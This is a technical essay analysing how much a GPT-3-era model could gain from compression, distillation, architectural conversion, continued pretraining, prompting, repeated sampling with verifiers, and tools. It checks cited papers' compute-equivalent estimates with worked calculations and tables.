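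### How far the savings can go

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that optimizations of this kind always have a limit, because a GPU can't be more than 100% busy and a weight can't take up less than one bit. Its author guesses that they might improve efficiency 20-fold over a careless early setup, and perhaps threefold over one that already has the easy improvements. Whether such gains count as algorithmic progress is disputed, but we can roughly calculate their limits for a model of GPT-3's size.

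A single request on A100s uses about 0.6% of their arithmetic capacity. Better use of the hardware can therefore give a one-time throughput gain of up to about 156 times. In the examples above, the cache lowers that limit to between 17 and 67 times.

Below about 3 bits a weight, at least with the methods of 2022, a user would have done better to switch to a smaller model, so the 16-fold memory saving from going from 16 bits to 1 was out of practical reach. Frantar and colleagues also compressed OPT-175B to about 2.2 bits a weight, which takes 48 GB and gives a perplexity of 9.58. OPT-30B at 4 bits has nearly the same perplexity, 9.63, and takes 15 GB.

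Compressing the weights also saves less when requests are batched. For one request with a full context, 4-bit weights cut the memory read per token from 360 GB to 97 GB, a factor of 3.7. On eight A100s filled with full-context requests, they would free enough memory to raise the batch from 29 to 56, and the memory read per token would fall from 22 GB to 11 GB, a factor of only 1.9. The KV cache would then account for about 86% of the memory read, so compressing the weights further would save very little. The cache can also be stored in fewer bits. Newer models shrink it much further with grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values, but GPT-3 would have to be altered and trained again to use it.

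## Can an old model be turned into a smaller or more modern one?

Compression leaves a model's layers and design unchanged. To change them, engineers can train a smaller model to imitate the old one, or rebuild parts of the old one and train it further so that the new parts work with the rest. Rebuilding can take little compute. In 2023, Google researchers shrank the KV cache of an already trained model using 5% of its pretraining compute, and it then ran more than five times as fast. Savings from imitation are harder to judge because the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the model being imitated.

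### What the student learns from

In distillation, the student model can learn from the teacher's probabilities or only from its text.

In the first case, both models read the same passage, and at each position the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

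loss = − Σ q(a) log p(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%. An ordinary training text contains one continuation, so it teaches that Canberra is right and that Sydney is as wrong as "banana". The teacher's probabilities also show which mistakes are reasonable.

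In the second case, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's written answers as if a person had written them. Each token is one sample from the teacher's probabilities, so over enough text the student learns those same probabilities from a noisier signal. This method works even if the two models have different vocabularies or the teacher is available only through a paid interface. People outside OpenAI had little choice but to use it with GPT-3, because the interface returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens.

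### DistilBERT and the missing 97% of the compute

The standard early example is DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues described in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). They gave it half as many layers as Google's BERT, copied every second BERT layer into it, and then trained it mainly to match BERT's output probabilities. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and ran about 60% faster. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5.

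DistilBERT lost much more on some tasks than that average suggests. One of the nine tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing gets about half the answers right. BERT scored 69.3% on it and DistilBERT 59.9%, so DistilBERT lost about half of BERT's margin over guessing.

The claim that DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's compute, which Epoch AI repeats, seems to come from confusing BERT with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained relative. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for about 720 GPU-hours and compared this only with RoBERTa's 24,576 GPU-hours, a ratio of 2.9%. DistilBERT may have saved no compute relative to BERT itself. The BERT model used as its teacher processed roughly 43 billion tokens in training, which by the 6N rule comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. DistilBERT's 720 GPU-hours come to the same amount if the GPUs ran at a tenth of their peak speed,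 and to more if they ran faster.

Starting from the teacher's weights also helped the student more than training on the teacher's probabilities. Starting from random weights instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, while dropping the loss on the teacher's probabilities lowered it by 3.0.

### GPT-3-era models as teachers

Most early work with GPT-3 as teacher trained a student model on text from GPT-3 to teach it a single skill. In the 2021 project Symbolic Knowledge Distillation, GPT-3 generated millions of short common-sense statements, a second model filtered out the bad ones, and a student about a hundredth of GPT-3's size trained on the rest. People rated the student's statements above GPT-3's own. The filter helps explain this, because the student trained only on GPT-3's better statements.

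Harder skills transferred less completely. In a 2022 Google experiment, T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, solved 8% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test. Fine-tuning it on worked solutions by GPT-3 raised this to 18%, and using PaLM's solutions instead raised it to 22%. PaLM itself solves about 57%.

Stanford's Alpaca (2023) was more general. Its developers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples generated by a refined descendant of GPT-3, and its answers looked much like those of this teacher model. But LLaMA had already been trained on a trillion tokens, over three times as many as GPT-3, and much of Alpaca's ability must have come from that training. Song and Zheng also cite later evidence that a student model can closely imitate its teacher's style but lack its competence.

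What would it cost to have GPT-3 teach a general-purpose model through its probabilities? Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the compute into three parts. With the usual shortcuts,

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher reading the same text, and the third is the teacher's pretraining. For a student with 6.7 billion parameters and 134 billion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, the bill depends heavily on where one stops counting:

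| Costs included | FLOP | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Also GPT-3 reading the text | 5.2 × 10²² | 9.7 |
| Also GPT-3's pretraining | 3.7 × 10²³ | 68 |

The second row is the sensible option for someone who already has GPT-3. But the same compute would train the student without a teacher on 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as much text, and that may well be a better use of it.

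Busbridge and colleagues tested this trade-off on students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, judging them by how well they predicted text. Ordinary training always caught up with distillation once the student had enough data or compute. Distillation was more efficient below a threshold of data or compute that rises with the student's size, provided that the teacher already existed or had other uses. Training a teacher for only one student was always worse than training the student without one. A stronger teacher could even produce a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it.

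### Letting the teacher grade the student's own text

A student that learns only from its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. One early slip can put it in a context that the teacher would never have written, and the errors then compound. On-policy distillation has the student train on its own answers instead. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, describes a simple version:

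1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer in one pass and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token receives the score log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.9. A long answer therefore yields thousands of scores, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may yield only one for the whole answer. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% on the AIME 2024 maths competition after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The comparison favours distillation because it assumes the stronger teacher already exists.

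Counting the compute used to run the teacher can change the result a good deal. Thinking Machines estimated that raising a similar model from 60% to 70% on AIME took a ninth as much compute as fine-tuning on more teacher-generated text would have, if that text already existed. If the teacher still had to generate it, the reduction was about 30-fold. Both figures rely on an extrapolation of how much text fine-tuning would have needed.

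By 2026, developers were using on-policy distillation for more than shrinking models. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a test in which a model learned to reason more briefly from a teacher model, with no reward for correct answers and no loss of performance. Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens per task, which using a smaller model doesn't automatically do. According to VESSL AI, a company that sells AI infrastructure, the developers of DeepSeek V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash used the method to combine several specialised models into one.

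### A modern teacher for GPT-3's old weights

One could also fine-tune GPT-3 on the output of a much newer model. Its scores would probably rise, perhaps by a lot, but most of the improvement would be capability that someone else had paid to develop in the newer model.

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, show how misleading the bookkeeping can get. They put the pretraining of Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the making of a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at 8.5 × 10²⁰, and conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient. But DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning the finished Qwen3-8B base model, so its full cost includes the 1.7 × 10²⁴ as well. Distillation added 0.05% to the student's bill and replaced none of it. The estimate also omits the teacher's pretraining, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (One error goes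 the other way. Wani and colleagues charge the teacher for using all 685 billion of its parameters on each token, when it uses about 37 billion.)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 10% on AIME 2024, and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.4%. Training GPT-3 on the same 600 million tokens of teacher text would take 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of its pretraining compute, so any gain would appear to need almost no extra compute.

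In 2020, though, nobody could have achieved that gain, because the teacher did not exist. Epoch AI explains in a note that distillation lowers the compute needed for a capability that some model already has, but doesn't let a developer with the same compute go beyond it. A fair account would also include the compute used to run the teacher and a share of the compute used to train it, divided among all the models and users it serves.

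Using a modern model to teach GPT-3 also has practical obstacles. The teacher usually has a different vocabulary, which makes the two models' probabilities awkward to compare. On-policy grading can make a bad token less likely without showing the student a better one. Song and Zheng note that a good alternative gets little direct help if the student almost never writes it. GPT-3 would therefore need to train first on text the teacher wrote. Many modern reasoning traces are also too long to fit in GPT-3's context window.

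### Giving old weights a newer kind of attention

GPT-3 stores a separate set of keys and values for each of the 96 heads in a layer. It could store far fewer with grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted trained models to this design. They averaged the weight matrices that produce the keys and values within each group, then continued pretraining on the original data for 5% of the original number of steps.

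They tested this on Google's T5-XXL, averaging the scores from seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks:

| Model | Sets of keys and values | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, original | One per head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL, converted | 8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| T5-XXL, converted | 1 | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-Large, original | One per head | 0.37 | 46.0 |

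With eight sets, the converted model was faster than the much smaller T5-Large and nearly as good as the original. It worked acceptably before any further training, but the version with a single set did not. Doubling the extra training to 10% brought little further improvement.

For GPT-3, eight sets of keys and values would mean 12 heads to a group and a cache one-twelfth as large. The matrices that produce the keys and values would also shrink, removing about 27 billion weights. Converting the model with five per cent of its pretraining compute would take 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the entire pretraining of GPT-J, but a busy service would quickly save that much compute. The evidence is indirect because it comes from T5, which, unlike GPT-3, has a separate encoder for its input. Ainslie and colleagues expected sharing to work even better in models like GPT-3, but they did not test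 one. They also had no model trained with grouped attention from the start for comparison.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs all the heads' keys and values from it. Two projects from 2025, MHA2MLA and TransMLA, converted Llama-2-7B to this design. They approximated the old key and value matrices by the product of two thinner ones, so that the intermediate result could serve as the short vector, and then trained the model on at most about 1% of its original data. Both reported cutting the key-value cache by more than 90%, although MHA2MLA's figure includes the savings from storing the cache in 4 bits.

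GPT-3 might be easier to convert than Llama. Llama rotates its keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. This rotation interferes with compressing the keys, so converting Llama required removing or isolating part of it. GPT-3 adds position information once, at the input, and its keys are a plain matrix product.

### Turning layers into experts

A mixture-of-experts model has several versions of its feed-forward layers, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. Sparse upcycling, which Google researchers published in 2022, makes one from a dense model by copying each feed-forward layer several times, adding a router, and continuing to train until the copies specialise. Upcycled T5 models outperformed their dense originals after extra training that used about half of the original pretraining compute. Sparse upcycling inspired the attention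 conversion by Ainslie and colleagues, which requires far less compute.

Upcycling makes a model more capable for the amount of computation it does, but no cheaper to run. About 116 billion of GPT-3's parameters are in feed-forward layers. With eight copies of each of these layers, the model would have nearly a trillion parameters and take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits. If the router chose one expert per token, the amount of computation would stay about the same.

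Some of the improvement comes from training longer. In 2024, Nvidia researchers separated this effect from that of upcycling by training a 15-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens, both unchanged and after upcycling. The dense version scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the upcycled version scored 67.6%.

### Why GPT-3's context is hard to extend

In pretraining, GPT-3 learned a table of 2,048 vectors, one for each position in its input. It adds the vector for each token's position to the token's embedding, and the table has no vector for position 2,049 or beyond.

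Many later models use rotary encoding instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a token at position m attends to one at position n, the result depends on (m − n) × θ, where θ is the fixed angle per position for that pair. The formula works for any position, including fractions. In 2023, researchers at Meta used this property to extend context lengths through position interpolation. To stretch a context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, they divide every position by four, so that position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and every angle stays within the range used in training. With this method, LLaMA models needed at most 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to handle 32,768 tokens. YaRN, a refinement that stretches fast and slow rotations by different amounts, used about 0.1% as much data as the original training.

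Dividing GPT-3's positions by four turns position 6,001 into 1,500.25, which has no row in the model's position table. A blend of rows 1,500 and 1,501 is a reasonable guess, but pretraining did not teach the model to interpret blends correctly. GPT-3's attention also has no built-in way to subtract one position from another. Its heads learned from examples which pairs of rows belong to neighbouring tokens, and they would have to relearn this at a quarter of the spacing.

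To handle longer documents, GPT-3 would need a longer table of position embeddings, filled by blending or copying old rows, and then further training on long documents. Longformer (2020) gives some reason to think this could work. It extended RoBERTa from 512 to 4,096 positions by copying the table eight times, and recovered the model's accuracy within a few thousand training steps. But Longformer's tokens mostly attend to close neighbours, so a token rarely attends to another with the same copied row. In a GPT-3 layer with full attention, this would happen constantly, and the model would have to learn to tell the two positions apart. The alternative is to replace the table with rotary encoding, which probably takes even more training because every layer has adapted to the old position signal.

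GPT-3's contemporaries differ in this respect:

| Model | How it encodes position | Beyond 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OPT | Learned table | No entries; needs a new table and further training |
| GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia | Rotary, on part of each head | Interpolation applies directly, with brief fine-tuning |
| BLOOM | A penalty on attention that grows with distance (ALiBi) | Runs unchanged, but distant tokens fade |

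BLOOM's advantage is smaller than it looks, because it can process a long document without making much use of the beginning. Even in the attention heads with the weakest distance penalty, each token of distance subtracts 1/256 from the attention score. At a distance of 4,000 tokens, this multiplies a token's weight by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so only an extremely strong match could offset the penalty.

Even if GPT-3's context window could be extended, the model would soon run into memory limits. At 32,768 tokens, the cache for one request would take up 155 GB. Grouped-query attention would reduce that to 13 GB, so it would make sense to convert the attention before extending the context.

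### Continuing the pretraining

The simplest way to modernise an old model is to continue pretraining it, preferably on better text or a better task. Minerva, for example, is PaLM trained further on scientific text. U-PaLM (2022) needed much less extra compute. Google trained PaLM further on a mixture of tasks that included filling in missing stretches of text, using about 0.1% more compute. After this training, a half-trained PaLM performed about as well as the finished one, which saved roughly half the compute without a stronger teacher model.

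Further training can also erase abilities a model already has. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions, on internal company documents, it became worse at following them. Mixing in chat answers written by Qwen3-8B itself helped preserve this ability, more than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did. InstructGPT had instruction training that could be lost in this way, but the original GPT-3 did not.

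The old weights contribute less the longer the extra training goes on. OpenAI made Codex, its 2021 programming model, by training GPT-3 models of up to 12 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens of code. Starting from GPT-3 made training converge faster, but the researchers saw no improvement in the final result over starting from scratch.

Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 20 tokens per parameter would take another 3.2 trillion tokens and 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 11 times the compute of its original pretraining. The original run would then account for less than a tenth of the total, so a developer with that budget would do better to start a new model with grouped attention and a longer context. Any gain would also come from pretraining.

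## How much more can an old model do with better prompts, sampling and tools?

Changing how people use a model of GPT-3's size can improve its answers without retraining, which takes a lot of compute. In 2022, Google researchers more than tripled PaLM's score on school maths problems by writing out the reasoning in the eight examples in its prompt. Gains of this kind are largest on tasks that need several steps or have checkable answers. Many of these methods also use more compute per question, because the model writes a longer answer or many answers.

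### The main survey

The figures usually cited come from a December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, who converted results from other papers into compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) and ran no experiments of their own. A CEG is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Across five categories (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and data for fine-tuning), the CEG was typically 5 to 30 on benchmarks that suited the technique. Adding a technique required one-time compute of at most about 10% of pretraining compute, and often below 0.1%. Most techniques left inference compute unchanged, but some raised it about 100-fold.

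| Technique | Models behind the estimate | CEG | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | GPT-J | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | GPT-3 | Over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieving similar text | DeepMind models up to 7.5 billion parameters | Over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
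| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | PaLM | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent with tree search (LATS) | GPT-3.5, compared with GPT-4 | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Verification | GPT-3, 6 and 175 billion | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Verification with feedback on each step | Models related to GPT-4 | About 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
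| AlphaCode's improvements | AlphaCode, 300 million and 1 billion | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | PaLM | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | 1 |
| Explanations from a stronger model | LLaMA-13B | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-written coding puzzles | GPT-Neo, up to 2.7 billion | Over 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

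Most of these estimates are based on GPT-3-era models, so they are direct evidence of how much such models could gain. They are probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues generally used the comparison with the largest gain when a benchmark allowed several, and the researchers behind the original papers had an incentive to choose benchmarks on which their techniques did well.

Some rows also measure something narrower than their labels suggest. The 13 for WebGPT measures the effect of giving the model eight times as many demonstrations of browsing, not the effect of giving it a browser. AlphaCode's solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.4% through changes to fine-tuning, then slipped to 12.2% when its developers added a better way of choosing among solutions, but the survey lists the whole gain under choosing. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper already put solved examples in the prompt, so that row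 doesn't measure a later improvement.

### Writing out the reasoning

GPT-3 was very sensitive to its prompt. Reordering the same solved examples in the prompt could move its accuracy on a sentiment test from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites that result and describes a more useful change. An ordinary prompt gives each example question with only its answer. A chain-of-thought prompt adds a few sentences of working before each answer, and the model then writes its own working for the new question. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same set for most of their arithmetic tests.

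A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can do little work on a long problem if it must answer first. But extra tokens alone don't explain the gain from reasoning before answering. LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, solved 14.3% of the GSM8K school maths problems when it reasoned first, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly. It solved 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots before answering, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer.

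Small models got worse:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | about 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | about 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

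The small models wrote fluent but illogical working, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting started to help at around 100 billion parameters, but it already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. PaLM-62B had seen about nine times as many training tokens per parameter as PaLM-540B, which may have helped.

The text-davinci-002 row is weak evidence about GPT-3. Wei and colleagues label the model "GPT-3 175B", but OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and according to later documentation it belonged to a newer line of models also trained heavily on code. The PaLM results are better evidence of what a large base model of the period could do with a prompt alone.

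Chain of thought helps little on problems that don't need step-by-step reasoning. PaLM-540B scored 94.1% on one-step arithmetic problems with or without it. On a test of common sense, text-davinci-002's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% when it used chain of thought. Writing out the reasoning can also make the output up to 10 times longer, according to Davidson and colleagues.

### Recalculating the gain from chain of thought

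We can check the survey's figure of 9 against the PaLM scores. All three PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their parameter counts.

1. Without chain of thought, PaLM-62B scores 9.6%.
2. With it, PaLM-62B scores 29.9%.
3. Without it, even PaLM-540B scores only 17.9%, so matching 29.9% would take a still larger model.
4. The CEG is therefore more than 540/62, or about 9.

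To replace this lower bound with an estimate, one has to guess how the ordinary score would rise beyond 540 billion parameters. Three simple curves pass exactly through the two ordinary scores, 9.6% and 17.9%, but they give very different answers:

| Assumed curve of score against compute | CEG at 62 billion | CEG at 540 billion | Predicted score of PaLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor | 52 | 56 | 5.3% |
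| S-curve (logistic) | 66 | 230 | 5.1% |
| Straight line on a logarithmic scale | 200 | 26,000 | 1.7% |

PaLM-8B scored 4.9%, which is evidence against the straight line. The S-curve and the power law fit about equally well, but under the S-curve the CEG is more than three times as large at 540 billion parameters as at 62 billion, while under the power law it is hardly larger. At 8 billion parameters the CEG is below 1 because the technique lowers the score.

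Estimates depend much less on the choice of curve when they stay within the range of the data. For verification with feedback on each step, Davidson and colleagues used scores of 52% for one model and 72% for another with 200 times the compute. The technique added 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. An S-curve through the same two scores gives about 7.

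Even the lower bound of 9 may be too high, because the largest PaLM was trained on so little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues also checked models from the AI company Anthropic, which were probably better trained. At 52 billion parameters, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks and meaningless on an eighth, where the larger model did worse than the smaller one. But most of these benchmarks test knowledge and common sense through multiple-choice questions, on which chain of thought helps less. The survey doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better training and how much from the different tasks.

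### Many attempts at the same problem

A model that samples its tokens at random will give different answers to the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposes taking a vote among them. The user gives the model a chain-of-thought prompt, samples many solutions, and submits the most common final answer. This requires no further training. Voting helps because correct solutions agree on the final answer even when their reasoning differs, while wrong answers tend to vary. If the model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote among 40 solutions will nearly always be right.

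Taking a majority vote over 40 solutions per problem raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from about 57% to 74%, but raised that of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, only from about 4% to 7%. When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more solutions makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

A trained verifier can sometimes pick out a correct solution even when most of the sampled solutions are wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used 7,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps, to train the GPT-3 verifiers behind the 26-fold gain described earlier. They fine-tuned a model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model on these labels to estimate, after every token, the probability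 that the solution would turn out right.

The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached about 55% on GSM8K with a verifier, close to what PaLM later reached with a prompt. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier, so the verifier may have relied on fairly coarse signs of quality. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. For the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

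They also extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same kind of verifier. The small model scored 68.2% without the verifier, after fine-tuning on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5. Much of the gain therefore came from distillation, and the model, Microsoft's Phi-1.5, was newer than GPT-3. Still, it was nearly 8 million times smaller than the extrapolated size, which is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations from GPT-3's scores.

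### Coverage, and why someone must recognise the right answer

Researchers measure the potential of repeated sampling by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k solutions is correct. The average over a benchmark is also called coverage. If someone has drawn n solutions to a problem and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 solutions, 3 of them correct, there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 contain no correct solution. So pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, compared with a pass@1 of 30%.

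Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at higher k. If each attempt has a 2% chance of solving any given problem, pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the chance is 4% on half the problems and zero on the rest, pass@1 is still 2%, but pass@100 is only 49%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, kept growing as they increased the number of attempts by four orders of magnitude. The 160-million-parameter version of Pythia solved 0.27% of a set of competition maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Generating 10,000 answers with this model takes about nine times as much arithmetic as generating one answer of the same length with GPT-3.

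The tiny model's success on half of the competition maths problems overstates its ability, because the test checks only the final answer. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, so a model that guesses plausible ones will get quite a few right in 10,000 tries. On competitive programming problems, where a lucky guess is nearly impossible, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had been trained on too little code. Repeated sampling can only find solutions that the model already has a real chance of producing.

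The user also has to find the correct solution. Choosing at random from 10,000 candidates is no better than asking once. Suppose 2 of them are correct, and a checker accepts both, along with 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves about 100 wrong solutions, and a random choice from the accepted ones will be right about 2% of the time. At this scale a checker has to be almost perfect. Test suites and proof checkers can come close, and where they are available, higher coverage directly improves performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Brown and colleagues raised a 2024 coding model's score from 15.9% to 56% with 250 attempts per bug. Essays and medical questions have no such checker, so a high pass@k is of little use for them.

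### Tools on GPT-J and GPT-3

Tools can handle tasks that a model does badly. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught GPT-J to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar, without thousands of human-labelled examples.

1. GPT-J saw a handful of demonstrations for each tool and inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text.
2. A program ran the calls and added the results.
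3. The program kept a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict. In a sentence about a hall with 18 rows of 24 seats, for example, a calculator result of 432 helps predict the total.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls.

On ASDiv, a set of simple maths problems, GPT-J scored 7.5%, Toolformer 40.4% and GPT-3 14.0%. Toolformer's CEG here is over 20 because it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to pretrain. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT-66B but not GPT-3, so its CEG is at least 7. In translation, the tool brought no significant gain. GPT-3 was given no solved examples, so the comparison understates what it could do with a good prompt. A calculator adds less to a strong model that writes out its reasoning. When Wei and colleagues had a program redo the arithmetic in PaLM-540B's solutions, the model's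 GSM8K score rose from 56.9% to 58.6%.

*WebGPT* (2021) is one of the few tool experiments on GPT-3 itself. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on about 6,200 demonstrations of people researching questions in a text-only browser. The model learned to search, follow links, save quotations and write an answer with references. OpenAI also trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and used it to choose the best of several answers. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

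Davidson and colleagues give this combination a CEG of over 220 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. That figure is a poor measure of compute, because larger GPT-3 models tended to be less truthful on the original version of the test, having learned the misconceptions better, so no realistic amount of extra pretraining would match the gain. Their figure of 1 for WebGPT's inference compute is also hard to accept unless it is per token, because the model has to read several web pages before it answers.

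### The exchange rate between training and inference

Many of these techniques let a developer save pretraining compute by spending more on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much of one replaces how much of the other:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
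| Tasks with steps in sequence or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is the least certain. It relies on AlphaCode's results with unlimited attempts, and the fitted curve extends over twice the range of the data. When AlphaCode could submit only 10 of its candidates, more sampling soon stopped helping, and cutting training compute tenfold required about 28 times as much inference compute. On Minerva's maths problems, even pass@k levelled off.

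Villalobos and Atkinson place GPT-3 near the middle of the range of possible trades between training compute and inference compute. OpenAI had neither pruned it nor trained a smaller model for longer to replace it, so similar performance was possible with less inference compute. GPT-3 also answered without chain of thought or search, so extra inference compute could improve its performance.

Suppose a tenfold reduction in pretraining compute raises inference compute 30-fold. For a model like GPT-3, this saves 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in pretraining but adds 10¹³ FLOP per token at inference. The extra inference compute would cancel the saving after about 28 billion tokens. If 300 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, as in an example by Villalobos and Atkinson, they would reach that total in a little over two hours.

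Later evidence is roughly consistent with this. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an essay from an AI safety institute, compares newer models on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger one reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many, although the essay gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly says that ten times the inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining, but it draws partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent support. Users pay for inference every time they run a model, but the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

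### Sampling whole answers more sharply

Since 2025, several groups have tried to get better reasoning out of base models by changing only the sampling method. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely answers much more likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose likely tokens more often. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A has a probability of 60%, split evenly among six continuations (10% each), and B has 40%, all on one continuation. Raising only the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them makes A the choice 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete answers makes B the choice 98% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is far larger than six times 0.1⁴. The method therefore avoids likely first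 steps after which the probability is spread over many continuations.

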